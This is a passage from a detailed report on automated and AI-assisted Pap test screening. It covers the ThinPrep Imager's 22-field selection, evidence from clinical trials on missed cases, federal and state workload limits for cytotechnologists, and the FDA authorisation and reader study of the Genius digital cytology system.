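The laboratory has to prepare the slide by the ThinPrep method and colour it with the company's stain, which makes cells darker than ordinary Pap stains do. The imager's algorithm picks out cells and groups of cells by features such as how dark their nuclei are. It stores the coordinates of the 22 fields in a database, and the motorised microscope retrieves them.

As the cytotechnologist steps through the fields, they look for abnormal cells and infections and check whether the sample contains enough cells. If every field looks normal, they can report the slide as negative. If any field looks abnormal, they mark it electronically, and the microscope then guides them across the entire cell spot. At the end, the microscope inks the marked places on the slide for the pathologist and sends the coordinates of those places back to the database.

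In the approval trial, the imager failed to read 7.1 percent of slides, most often because of air bubbles, and staff screened those slides manually. A later model combines the scanner and the microscope and scans a slide in about 90 seconds. It keeps the 22-field rule, according to *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, the label from Cytyc's successor, Hologic.

### Why the reviewer can't see a selection error

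If the imager passes over the only abnormal cells on a slide, every field it selects looks normal and nothing triggers a search of the whole slide. Even a careful cytotechnologist then reports the slide as negative, with no sign that abnormal cells were missed.

Some selection errors are caught by luck. A cytotechnologist who marks a harmless cell out of caution must search the whole slide, and may find abnormal cells that the imager did not select. Unnecessary whole-slide reviews therefore give some protection, although they take time.

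Let *s* be the share of abnormal slides on which the imager shows at least some abnormal cells, and *r* the share of those slides that the cytotechnologist recognises. Leaving lucky finds aside,

sensitivity = *s* × *r*.

Suppose *s* is 95 percent and *r* is 85 percent. Of 1,000 abnormal slides, the cytotechnologist finds about 808, misses about 142 through recognition errors, and misses the other 50 because the machine selects no fields that contain their abnormal cells. Even perfect attention would raise the total found only to 950.

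Manual screening has no selection errors, but the cytotechnologist has to spot a few abnormal cells among 120 fields instead of 22. The imager improves on manual screening only if cytotechnologists gain more by concentrating on fewer fields than they lose by not seeing the rest. If manual screening finds 80 percent of abnormal slides, *r* must be above 80 ÷ 95, or about 84 percent, for the imager to do better.

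### The approval trial

Cytyc's trial ran for 11 months at four US laboratories. Cytotechnologists screened each slide manually and then, 48 days later, with the imager. Of the 10,359 women enrolled, 9,550 qualified for the main comparison. Three independent pathologists decided the true category of every slide for which the two readings differed or were both abnormal. They also examined a random sample of 428 of the 8,550 slides that were negative on both readings. The table shows the results as Hologic later published them.

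| True category | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, imager | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US or worse | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) |
| LSIL or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| HSIL or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Specificity was about the same with both methods. Only the improvement for ASC-US or worse was statistically reliable, and it ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 14.4 between laboratories.

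The sensitivities for high-grade disease look low because a slide counted as found only if the reader also called it high-grade. Readers rarely missed high-grade disease entirely. Of the 138 slides that the panel classed as HSIL, readers called two negative with the imager and six without it.

The absolute figures are less certain than the comparison between methods. In the sample of 428 double negatives, the panel found three slides with ASC-US and none with anything worse. But that result is still compatible with a high-grade rate of up to 0.7 percent, or about 60 slides among all 8,550 double negatives, and the panel found only 139 high-grade slides in the rest of the trial. Slides that both methods missed would lower both sensitivities, so they matter less when choosing between the methods.

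Readers using the imager also reported fewer of the findings that the algorithm was not designed to look for. They recorded harmless changes, such as infection and inflammation, on 293 slides, compared with 405 on manual screening. They recognised eight of the 58 samples that the panel judged unsatisfactory, while manual screeners recognised 17. The imager picks fields that contain interesting cells, so a sparse slide may seem to contain more cells than it does. In response, Cytyc recommended that cytotechnologists count cells, either in the 22 fields or along a line across the slide.

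The company tested selection more directly on 33 slides from women with cancer, some with as few as five cancer cells. Cytotechnologists who could look only at the 22 selected fields found abnormal cells on all 33 slides, so in practice each slide would have gone to whole-slide review. But a test of only 33 slides can't rule out that the imager misses up to 9 percent of such cancers. It also provides little evidence about early precancer, whose cells may be harder for the algorithm to select.

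### Better results in Sydney, worse ones in Manchester

*Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager compared with conventional cytology* (Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of 55,164 pairs of slides in Sydney. For each pair, a clinician smeared a conventional slide, then rinsed what was left on the instrument into a vial for a ThinPrep slide. The laboratory screened the conventional slide manually and the ThinPrep slide with the imager, and neither reader knew the other's result.

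The researchers looked at biopsies from women for whom only one of the two slides had crossed the threshold for referral. They found 133 cases of high-grade disease where only the imager-read slide had crossed it, and 62 where only the conventional slide had. The imager-read slides therefore revealed 71 more cases, or 1.29 for every 1,000 women screened, but led to 170 more biopsies. The result held when a pathologist reread the biopsies without knowing the Pap results.

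The British trial *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reached the opposite conclusion. A large laboratory in Manchester read 48,271 liquid-based slides with an imager and then manually. It read another 24,566 only manually, so that manual screeners would not know which slides had already been through an imager. Staff left no ink on the slides during the first reading, and each woman's care followed the worse of the two results. About half the imager-read slides went through the ThinPrep imager and the rest through FocalPoint GS, which directs the screener to ten fields.

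The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning precancer serious enough to treat, or cancer, confirmed by biopsy. Both readings found 577 of these cases. Manual reading alone found another 83 and imager reading alone another 31. The sensitivity of imager reading relative to manual reading was therefore

(577 + 31) ÷ (577 + 83) = 0.92,

with a 95 percent range of 0.89 to 0.95. (The trial's summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, but the counts don't support that.) Imager reading found 8 percent fewer cases of CIN2+ and 5 percent fewer of the more severe CIN3+. It was slightly better at clearing healthy women, with a specificity of 97.3 percent against 96.8. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it.

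Both imagers contributed to the loss. Among women having routine screening, the relative sensitivity for CIN2+ was 0.92 for the ThinPrep imager and 0.90 for FocalPoint. In English laboratories, a second screener also checks the whole of every apparently negative slide, taking about 90 seconds. The Manchester laboratory did this after both imager and manual readings, which gave it a chance to catch the imager's selection errors. The US label does not require this check on every negative slide, so the loss could be greater in a laboratory that does only what the label requires.

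MAVARIC also provided a figure missing from the published accounts of AutoPap's approval. FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, marked 22 percent of slides as needing no further review. The women with these slides accounted for ten, or 3.1 percent, of the CIN2+ cases detected among all women whose slides went through FocalPoint. In the previous section's invented example, leaving slides unviewed stopped being worthwhile once this share reached about 9 percent.

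### Why the trials disagree

| Study | Compared imager reading with | Decided the truth by | Result for high-grade disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval trial | Manual reading of the same slide | Panel of pathologists | 5.8 points more sensitive, possibly by chance |
| Davey and colleagues | Manual reading of a conventional smear | Biopsy | 1.29 more cases per 1,000 women |
| Kitchener and colleagues | Manual reading of the same slide | Biopsy | 8% fewer cases |

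The Sydney study changed both how slides were made and how they were read. A smaller trial by Roberts and colleagues, summarised by Kitchener and colleagues, helps to separate the effects of the two changes. Each of its 11,416 samples produced a conventional slide, read manually, and a ThinPrep slide, read both manually and with the imager. There were 28 false negatives with the conventional slides, 14 with the imager and nine with manual reading of the ThinPrep slides. The imager's sensitivity for high-grade disease was 81.1 percent, against 86.8 percent for manual reading of the same slides, a ratio of 0.93.

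The difference between 14 and nine could easily be due to chance, but the ratio is very close to MAVARIC's. On these figures, the imager does better than manual reading of old-style smears and slightly worse than manual reading of ThinPrep slides. Much of the gain in Sydney probably came from the liquid-based slides. It is hard to say how much, because Davey and colleagues found the existing evidence insufficient to show that such slides are more accurate than smears.

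The disagreement between the US trial and MAVARIC is harder to explain, because both compared two readings of the same slide. Their results for LSIL or worse are compatible. The bottom of the US range, a loss of 5.0 percentage points from 79.7%, corresponds to a relative sensitivity of 0.94, which is within the range for MAVARIC's ThinPrep slides. But the American readers found more minor abnormalities with the imager, while the British readers found fewer, which accounted for much of the British loss. Minor abnormalities mattered in MAVARIC because women with low-grade cells and a positive HPV test went for further examination, where doctors sometimes found CIN2+.

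Readers differ in how readily they call a cell atypical, which could explain the conflicting findings on minor abnormalities. The US trial used only two cytotechnologists at each laboratory, so the habits of a few people could have affected the result. The choice of reference also matters, because a panel looking at a slide decides what its cells show, while a biopsy shows whether the woman has disease that needs treatment.

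MAVARIC gives better evidence of what happens when a laboratory replaces manual reading of liquid-based slides with an imager. It included 707 cases of CIN2+ and was publicly funded, and no manufacturer took part in its conduct or analysis. Its main weakness is that all the readings took place in one laboratory.

Many smaller studies favour the imager. Kitchener and colleagues list several laboratories that reported 20 to 70 percent more HSIL after adopting it, but these laboratories compared different women in different periods. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging System*, avoided that problem by reading the same 1,500 slides manually and with the imager, and found 20 percent more HSIL with the imager. That increase would be only one to three extra slides at the rates of high-grade disease in the US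 trial.

### Which misses were the machine's

An imager that misses cases because it selects the wrong fields needs a better algorithm or more fields. More fields could make matters worse, however, if cytotechnologists are overlooking cells that the imager has already shown them.

MAVARIC investigated slides on which the two readings had disagreed and the woman was found to have CIN2+. Two pathologists and the laboratory coordinator re-examined the selected fields without knowing the original results. If they also saw nothing abnormal, they attributed the miss to the imager. Most of the misses were recognition errors, in which the screener had viewed the fields containing the abnormal cells but had not recognized them.

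In *Utility of the Thin Prep Imaging System® in the detection of squamous intraepithelial abnormalities*, Barroeta, Reilly and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier negative Pap tests from women whose later tests showed HSIL. Their laboratory reported HSIL on 180 of its 111,080 Pap tests in 2007. In 45 of these cases, an imager-screened test within the previous year had been negative. Two screeners who did not know the outcome re-examined the original 22 fields on the earlier slides, and the whole slides were then screened manually.

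| Second look at the earlier slide | Cases | Likely cause of the negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Still negative | 31 | No recognisable abnormal cells on the slide |
| Abnormal cells inside the 22 fields | 9 | Recognition error |
| Abnormal cells only outside the 22 fields | 4 | Selection error |

These add up to 44, and the paper's abstract does not account for the remaining case. Of the 13 misses with an identified cause, nine (69 percent) were recognition errors. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 40 to 90 percent, so the study supports MAVARIC's finding but adds little precision. In the largest group, the clinician's brush may have missed the lesion, or the disease may have developed after the test. No review of the slide by a person or machine could have prevented those negatives.

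Barroeta and colleagues reported sensitivities for any abnormality of 99.95 percent for the imager and 99.89 percent for the cytotechnologists. Both figures are almost certainly too high, because the study appears to have counted as misses only slides from women who had an HSIL result within a year. That leaves out missed lesions that healed or had not yet been found. For HSIL alone, the imager missed 0.92 percent and the cytotechnologists 0.4 percent, but those rates probably represent only two missed slides and one.

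Martin, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Does total manual rescreening of negative pap tests … add any value?*, looked for missed abnormalities without waiting for a later diagnosis. Cytotechnologists called 3,340 slides negative on the 22 fields, then each screened their own slides in full. The full screening changed the final result to abnormal for 181 slides, or 5.4 percent. Of these, 147 were ASC-US, 19 LSIL, nine atypical glandular cells and six ASC-H. None was HSIL, and follow-up biopsies found one case of CIN2.

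The researchers concluded that full rescreening was unnecessary. That is reasonable for most of the 181 slides, since only 29 percent of those with an HPV result were positive, compared with about half of the ASC-US cases in the Rochester laboratory described below. Many of Martin's cases were therefore probably harmless cells that looked suspicious on a second search. The evidence on HSIL is weaker. Finding none in 3,340 slides is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 1,100. In the US trial, high-grade disease ranged from about one slide in 250 to one in 90, depending on the laboratory, so the imager procedure could still have been missing a noticeable share of it.

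The study also can't show how many of the 181 misses were due to the imager and how many to the reader, because a full search covers the 22 fields again. Having the same person do both searches probably hid some recognition errors, since someone who has just dismissed a cell as normal is likely to dismiss it again.

Recognition errors can also depend on the equipment, even when the procedure stays the same. Hologic tested its newer imager against the old one on 2,520 slides of known diagnosis. Readers at three laboratories identified 67.5 percent of the slides with HSIL or worse using the newer machine and 59.6 percent using the older one, while specificity fell from 95.1 to 94.0 percent. The new machine may have selected better fields or displayed them more clearly, or readers may have called more cells abnormal. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

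### Do reviewers search whole slides less often over time?

A cytotechnologist who has marked hundreds of fields and then found nothing wrong on the rest of the slide might start to let doubtful cells pass. There would then be fewer whole-slide reviews, so fewer of the machine's selection errors would be found by chance. The number of ASC-US reports indirectly indicates whether this is happening, because a cytotechnologist has to mark a doubtful cell before it can be reported as ASC-US.

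Thrall, Russell and colleagues (2008), in *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System*, reviewed a year of tests at the University of Rochester, beginning ten months after the laboratory adopted the imager. The laboratory had too few of the special microscopes, so cytotechnologists screened about two-thirds of the slides manually, choosing them more or less at random. The laboratory reported ASC-US on 4.23 percent of 23,103 imager-screened slides and 4.20 percent of 45,789 manually screened ones. The share of ASC-US cases that tested positive for HPV was also similar, at 47.4 percent with the imager and 50.2 percent with manual screening.

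Thrall and colleagues cite two other laboratories where the rates moved in opposite directions. In one, ASC-US reports rose from 4.09 to 6.52 percent of tests in the first year with the imager, with a sharp change in the early months. In the other, they fell from 5.59 to 4.72 percent. The share of ASC-US cases that tested positive for HPV fell in the first laboratory and rose in the second, which suggests that readers in the first had become quicker to call a cell atypical and those in the second slower. Rochester's pathologists saw the HPV results of their own ASC-US cases and tried to keep the positive share near 50 percent, which may be why the rates there matched so closely.

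These figures don't show a general decline in caution, but they are a poor test for one. They cover about a year of use, and they leave out every case in which a cytotechnologist marked a field, searched the slide and still reported it as negative. A tired or overconfident reader would probably stop doing those reviews first.

The imager already stores the coordinates of marked fields, so a laboratory could count whole-slide reviews directly. Recording each reader's work is also practical. In *Cervical cytology reading times*, Davey, Irwig and colleagues took the reading times of 41 cytologists from seven months of routine laboratory data. A useful log would include four measures for each cytotechnologist.

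| Measure | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Slides marked for whole-slide review ÷ slides screened with the imager | A fall could reflect less disease, better judgement or less care |
| Whole-slide reviews that end in an abnormal report ÷ all whole-slide reviews | A rise suggests that the reader now marks only the more obvious abnormalities |
| HPV-positive ASC-US cases ÷ all ASC-US cases tested | A rise suggests that the reader has become slower to call cells atypical |
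| Time spent on the 22 fields of negative slides | A sharp fall is a reason to check the reader's work |

The laboratory would need several months of data for each person. If a cytotechnologist screens 1,000 slides a month and marks 10 percent of them, a drop to 8 percent in a single month could easily be chance, but the same drop from one three-month period to the next would be hard to explain by chance. The laboratory should also compare each person with colleagues who receive similar slides, because HPV vaccination will reduce the number of abnormal slides for everyone.

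To find out whether a reader with a falling rate is missing disease, the laboratory could take a sample of that reader's negative slides and show the same 22 fields to a colleague who doesn't know the result. Any abnormal cells the colleague found in those fields would count as recognition errors. The colleague would then search the rest of each slide for selection errors. Choosing slides from women who tested positive for HPV would reveal more misses for the same work, but the result could not be used as the reader's overall miss rate.

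## How many machine-assisted slides one person may screen

A cytotechnologist in a hurry can overlook abnormal cells even when the imager has selected the right fields. Federal rules therefore limit a day's screening to 100 slides examined in full, or 200 if the cytotechnologist looks only at the fields a machine has selected. Regulators set the higher limit on the assumption that a machine-assisted slide takes half the work of an ordinary one, and they had little evidence about how people perform over a full day at that pace.

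### The federal ceiling and the individual limit

The ceiling comes from CLIA. Before that law, some laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or gave them quotas of more than 200 manually screened slides a day, the pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The regulation now allows one person at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. The count includes slides from other parts of the body and work at other laboratories, so a second job doesn't bring a second allowance. Anyone who screens for less than eight hours has a lower limit:

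maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.

The formula allows one slide every 4.8 minutes, or 50 slides in four hours. As an extreme example, Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory that screened one slide a year could break the rule by finishing it in four minutes.

The technical supervisor, the pathologist in charge of the cytology laboratory, must also set a personal limit for each person who does the first screening of slides, including other pathologists. The supervisor bases the limit on that person's accuracy, judged from rescreened negatives and pathologists' checks of abnormal slides, and must reassess it at least every six months. The regulation, which Roberson (2012) quoted to a federal advisory committee, sets 100 slides as an "absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. Otherwise laboratories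 could treat the maximum as a minimum, and a careful screener who needed six minutes a slide would look unproductive.

In practice, Bredt estimated, supervisors set the personal limits of 95 to 99 percent of cytotechnologists at the maximum. Inspectors cited one laboratory for having no written procedure for setting and reassessing its technical supervisor's own limit (*Statement of Deficiencies*, 2021). They cited another for having no procedures for reducing limits on short days or for recording slides and hours (*Statement of Deficiencies*, 2024).

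Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch someone screening too many slides. He found the violations himself with a calculator, to the laboratory's complete surprise. The laboratory then had to rescreen every slide the person had examined that day.

### How a slide came to count as a half

When the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day. Five years later it set the limit for FocalPoint GS at 170. The original ThinPrep label, Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System*, counted slides that needed full manual review toward the 200 and capped them at 100. It did not explain how to combine the two limits on a day that included both kinds of slides.

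Laboratories counted machine-assisted slides differently. A slide that a cytotechnologist first viewed on the imager and then searched in full could count as half a slide, because it had gone through the imager, or as a whole slide, because it had been reviewed manually. Inspectors from CMS and from the College of American Pathologists also counted differently. In August 2009 CMS asked the FDA to clarify the rule.

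The FDA answered in July 2010 with a safety notice, FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. It covered both imagers and gave three weights, in units called slide equivalents:

- selected fields only: 0.5
- full manual review only: 1
- selected fields followed by full manual review: 1.5

The day's total may not exceed 100. According to Faison (2012), the FDA also made the manufacturers revise their labels and send bulletins to customers. Because CLIA requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices, the revised labels made the counting rule binding.

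The correction reduced the amount of work a laboratory could assign. Suppose a cytotechnologist views 200 slides on the ThinPrep imager and searches 30 of them in full. The original label allowed this. Under the 2010 rule the day comes to 170 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5 = 130, which is 30 over the limit. If *f* is the share of imager slides that need full review, the average slide counts as 0.5 + *f*, and the most a person can screen in eight hours is

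100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*).

| Imager slides that need full review | Maximum slides in 8 hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 144 seconds |
| 10% | 166 | 173 seconds |
| 15% | 153 | 187 seconds |
| 20% | 142 | 202 seconds |
| 30% | 125 | 230 seconds |

A cytotechnologist can therefore reach 200 only on a day when no slide needs a full search.

Some people in the field argued that a slide with both reviews should count as one, because the first look has already given the screener an impression of it. Bredt saw some merit in this. But the full search would then add only half a slide to the count, so the screener would have half the time of an ordinary full search for a slide that is more likely than most to be abnormal.

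The weights can also affect how willing screeners are to mark a doubtful cell, because each full search uses as much of the allowance as two slides viewed only in selected fields. A manager who counts slides rather than slide equivalents will miss this extra work and think a cautious screener is slow.

### A mixed day

Moriarty thought that cytotechnologists working a full day might screen for 6.5 or 7 hours at most. For 6.5 hours of screening, the limit is 6.5 × 100 ÷ 8 = 81.25 slide equivalents. The following example shows a hypothetical day.

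| Work | Slides | Weight | Slide equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imager slides, selected fields only | 70 | 0.5 | 35 |
| Imager slides, selected fields and then full review | 14 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Slides the imager could not read | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Negative slides rescreened in full as quality control | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Smears from other parts of the body | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 107 | | 79 |

The day's workload is legal even though the cytotechnologist has examined 107 slides. One more imager slide with a full search would bring the total to 80.5 slide equivalents, and a second would bring it to 82, which is over the limit. A laboratory that forgot to adjust the limit for the shorter day would think the cytotechnologist could still screen another 21 slide equivalents.

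### Seconds per slide and per field

The ceiling of 100 slides in eight hours allows an average of 288 seconds for a full manual review and 144 seconds for a slide that counts as half. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation to the advisory committee, gives the same averages as 4.8 and 2.4 minutes, and lists 7.2 minutes for a slide that gets both reviews.

The daily limit in the current label, Hologic's *ThinPrep Imaging System Review Scope Operator's Manual* (2019), also covers reading the patient's history, recording the result and deciding where the slide goes next, so only part of that time is spent looking at cells. Even if those tasks took no time, 144 seconds would leave about 6.5 seconds for each of the 22 fields. A full review covers about 120 fields in 288 seconds, or 2.4 seconds each. The imager therefore halves the time per slide but gives the cytotechnologist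 more time for each field.

If a cytotechnologist takes an hour of breaks in an eight-hour day and the laboratory still allows 100 slide equivalents, these averages fall to 252 and 126 seconds. New York prevents this by counting only the hours spent examining slides.

### Stricter limits

In 2011, an American Society of Cytopathology task force on productivity with imagers recommended no more than seven hours of Pap screening in an eight-hour shift, with mandatory breaks, and an average of no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's 2010 method. It also recommended that cytotechnologists search at least 15 percent of slides in full. The recommendations appear in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening* (Elsheikh, 2012).

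Some states set limits below the federal one. According to Bredt, laboratories that are in California or screen slides from there must limit each screener to 80 slides a day. New York's current limit is also 80 Pap slides, though a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the limit to 100 and dropping the separate approval procedure (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). Supervisors would still have to reassess the limits of new imager users every three months in the first year, instead of every six. New York cannot raise its limit above 100 because state law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires any state workload standard to be at least as strict as the federal one.

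| Limit or recommendation | Slides | Hours | Time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | 100 | 8 | 288 seconds |
| New York, current | 80 | 8 | 360 seconds |
| New York, proposed | 100 | 8 | 288 seconds |
| Task force | 70 on average | 7 | 360 seconds |

The task force's figure and New York's current standard are both six minutes a slide, but the task force's is an average for the laboratory, so it would let some people work faster. If exactly 15 percent of imager slides need a full search, the task force's figure comes to about 107 slides a day, compared with 153 under the federal rule.

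### Does faster screening miss more?

The federal ceiling of 100 rests on expert consensus, according to Gutierrez. Moriarty said more bluntly that people had decided on the numbers without scientific backing. She told Paxton that recent studies had found the Pap test less sensitive as workload rose. She thought regulators should decide how sensitive the test needs to be and then set the limit at the workload that achieves it. A group of professional societies asked for the imager limits to be reassessed with this in mind, in a presentation by Birdsong (2012) that cited research by Elsheikh and colleagues. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, the consultant Gill (2012) thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number alone would not be enough.

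Bredt knew pathologists who believed that some cytotechnologists screen better at higher volumes because they get into a rhythm. That may be true, and it is a good argument for personal limits, as long as supervisors check accuracy before raising anyone's limit.

The ThinPrep approval trial recorded screening rates at each laboratory. Hologic reports the rates as slides per eight-hour day, although many working days were shorter. The last column compares sensitivity for ASC-US or worse with that of manual screening.

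| Laboratory | Average hours a day with the imager | Average slides per 8 hours | Fastest day, per 8 hours | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 153 | 206 | +1.1 points |
| 2 | 7.8 | 109 | 131 | +14.4 points |
| 3 | 4.5 | 204 | 320 | +13.6 points |
| 4 | 5.1 | 138 | 198 | −2.8 points |

Only the second laboratory's cytotechnologists used the imager for nearly full days, and they never screened faster than 131 slides per eight hours. The rate of 320, or 90 seconds a slide, came from someone who averaged 4.2 hours a day with the imager. People may not be able to sustain a four-hour pace for eight hours, so these figures are weak support for a daily limit of 200.

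The results from the four laboratories don't show that speed caused misses. The slowest and fastest gained almost the same amount of sensitivity, but with so few laboratories, differences in staff and patients could easily hide an effect of speed.

The trial also didn't record the time spent on each slide, so it could not show directly that viewing the selected fields takes half as long as a full review. The CDC later commissioned a timing study and planned to invite all 1,245 US cytology laboratories, according to its *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure*. Participation was voluntary, so the laboratories that pushed their staff hardest may not have taken part.

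Gutierrez presented results from 102 cytotechnologists. The median times for slides that needed only a full manual review fitted the limit of 100 slides fairly well. If regulators instead used the 75th percentile, a time long enough for three-quarters of such slides, they might have to change the limit. Review times can show whether the limit matches how fast people work, but regulators would also need to measure accuracy to find out whether people miss more when they work faster.

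Gutierrez also outlined a system of personal weights. The imager's software would start each cytotechnologist with weights based on the median times, then update them from that person's performance over the previous two to four weeks. This would suit people who are naturally quick or slow. It could also reward careless work, because someone who started to skim would get lower weights and could then screen more slides. Restricting the weights to a range taken from the CDC data, as Gutierrez suggested, would limit this problem, but including accuracy in the update would address it more directly.

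### The half-slide weight for Genius

When the FDA authorised Genius in 2024, it gave the digital system the same weight of 0.5. A full manual review of the glass slide adds 1. In one example from the FDA summary, a cytotechnologist reviews 180 cases on screen only and six both on screen and on glass, for a total of 180 × 0.5 + 6 × 1.5 = 99.

A Genius slide counts the same whether or not the reader searches the rest of the digital image. With the ThinPrep imager, searching the whole slide raises the count from 0.5 to 1.5, which gives the cytotechnologist time for the search. As the rule is written, a Genius reader gets extra time only by going back to the glass slide. Someone close to the daily limit therefore has less reason to look beyond the gallery, even though the whole image is on the same screen. A full main gallery has 30 images, so 144 seconds allows 4.8 seconds for each, before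 any wider search.

The evidence for the weight includes review times for 12 cytotechnologists at four laboratories, who each read about 490 cases. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Only one had a median above 144 seconds, so the limit seems generous at first.

But the length of a day's work depends on the average time per case, which a few slow cases can raise well above the median. One reader had a median of 104 seconds but spent more than 644 seconds on one case in 20. The FDA's summary doesn't give the averages, so it is unclear how many of the 12 readers could have finished 200 cases in eight hours.

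The FDA also looked for a link between each reader's median review time and accuracy at the ASC-US threshold. It reported correlation coefficients of 0.003 for sensitivity and 0.180 for specificity, and concluded that review time did not appear to affect performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. However, the graphs in the summary appear to label the same numbers as *r*², the square of the correlation. If those labels are correct, the correlation for specificity is about either 0.42 or −0.42, a moderate relationship.

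Whichever label is correct, 12 readers are too few to rule out an important effect. If a sample of 12 shows almost no correlation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. If it were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it less than 40 percent of the time.

A workload limit needs to reflect what happens when the same person speeds up or gets tired. The comparison between readers also can't show this, and adding more readers would not help. The fastest reader, with a median of 46 seconds, recognised 92.3 percent of the abnormal cases, while a reader who took 116 seconds recognised 81.3 percent. The faster reader may be more skilled, and might have found still more by slowing down.

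The study conditions also differed from routine screening. The readers did not work on the study full time, so it did not test their attention on the two-hundredth case of a shift. Between 31 and 39 percent of the cases were abnormal, compared with 4 to 9 percent in the ThinPrep trial, and it is easier to stay alert when abnormal cases are frequent.

Other studies give very different times for the same system. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* found an average review time of 70.1 seconds with Genius and 138.0 seconds with the ThinPrep imager. In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening*, cytotechnologists averaged 3.8 minutes with Genius and 7.1 minutes with a microscope. Genius took 54 percent as long as the microscope, so a weight of a half describes the relative effort well. But at 3.8 minutes each, the 200 cases a day that this weight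 allows would take those readers almost 13 hours, far more than they could manage.

A better test would have the same people read ordinary caseloads at 100 and 200 cases a day, in random order, and compare what they missed. It would need nearly 700 abnormal cases at each pace to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent. If 5 percent of cases were abnormal, that would mean about 14,000 cases at each pace, or a total of 210 days of screening, which twelve readers could finish in under four weeks.

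## Digital slides and galleries of cells chosen by AI

Genius, which the FDA authorised on 31 January 2024, shows the cytotechnologist images on a screen instead of cells on a glass slide. A neural network searches the whole cell spot and selects a gallery of 30 images, each showing a single cell or a small cluster. The ThinPrep imager's 22 fields cover nearly a fifth of the slide, so a Genius reader who looks only at the gallery sees much less of the sample and depends more on the machine's selection.

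### How Genius builds the gallery

Cells on a slide lie at slightly different depths, so one photograph can't show them all in focus. The Genius scanner photographs the whole cell spot at several depths and merges the sharpest parts into one flat image of more than six billion pixels. *Comparison of the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System* (2023), an early study of the system, reports 14 depths.

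The network then selects the cells most likely to matter for the diagnosis. According to the FDA's summary, the gallery shows them in five rows of six, and the reader can open six more in each row, for a total of 60. Each row corresponds to particular diagnostic categories. Abnormal cells have priority in the first four rows, then cells that help the reader judge whether the sample is adequate. The last row shows any infectious organisms. The software also counts the squamous cells on the slide.

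Selecting an image takes the reader to that place in the picture of the whole cell spot, where they can zoom, look around and mark cells for the pathologist. The FDA authorised one fixed version of the network, which does not learn from the slides it processes, so a change in a laboratory's results can't come from the network retraining itself.

### The authorisation and the instructions

The FDA received Hologic's application in August 2021, according to the agency's letter to the company, and took 29 months to decide. It used its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that carry low or moderate risk. The decision created a category for digital cervical cytology systems with AI and set special controls, which are conditions that every device in the category must meet.

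The FDA's summary lists two main risks: the software may fail to put abnormal cells in the gallery, and the reader may misinterpret the images or operate the system incorrectly. These largely correspond to selection errors and recognition errors. The FDA relies on design testing, performance studies and labelling to control both risks. It adds user training for the second, though training can't help a reader recognise cells that the gallery leaves out.

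Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the US instructions for use, requires readers to examine every object in the gallery, because the objects are not shown in ranked order. It is less clear whether this includes the 30 extra images, which the FDA's summary describes as available "as needed". If the reader is still uncertain after viewing the whole gallery, someone should examine the glass slide under a microscope. Hologic has not tested how well readers do when they search only the digital image of the cell spot and ignore the gallery.

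These instructions leave more to the reader's judgement than those for the ThinPrep imager, which require a search of the whole slide after one abnormal-looking field. A reader using Genius who is sure about the cells in the gallery can make a normal or abnormal diagnosis without searching further. The rule for going back to the glass slide depends on the reader feeling unsure, but in the ECG experiments confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

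Genius was still the only device in its US category in mid-2026. Innolitics' *QYV · Digital Cervical Cytology Slide Imaging System With Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* lists one device, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, a review from May 2026, also describes Genius as the only cleared system. The FDA's definition of the category includes systems for conventional smears, while Genius reads only ThinPrep slides. Genius has had approval in Europe since 2021, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*.

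### The FDA reader study

The main evidence for authorisation was a study of 1,994 slides at four US laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist read all of that laboratory's slides, first under an ordinary microscope, then with the ThinPrep imager and finally with Genius, with at least 14 days between readings. A separate panel decided the true category of each slide and found 1,960 satisfactory, which gave 5,880 readings with each method.

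| True category | Sensitivity: manual | Imager | Genius | Specificity: manual | Imager | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US or worse | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| LSIL or worse | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| ASC-H or worse | 79.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

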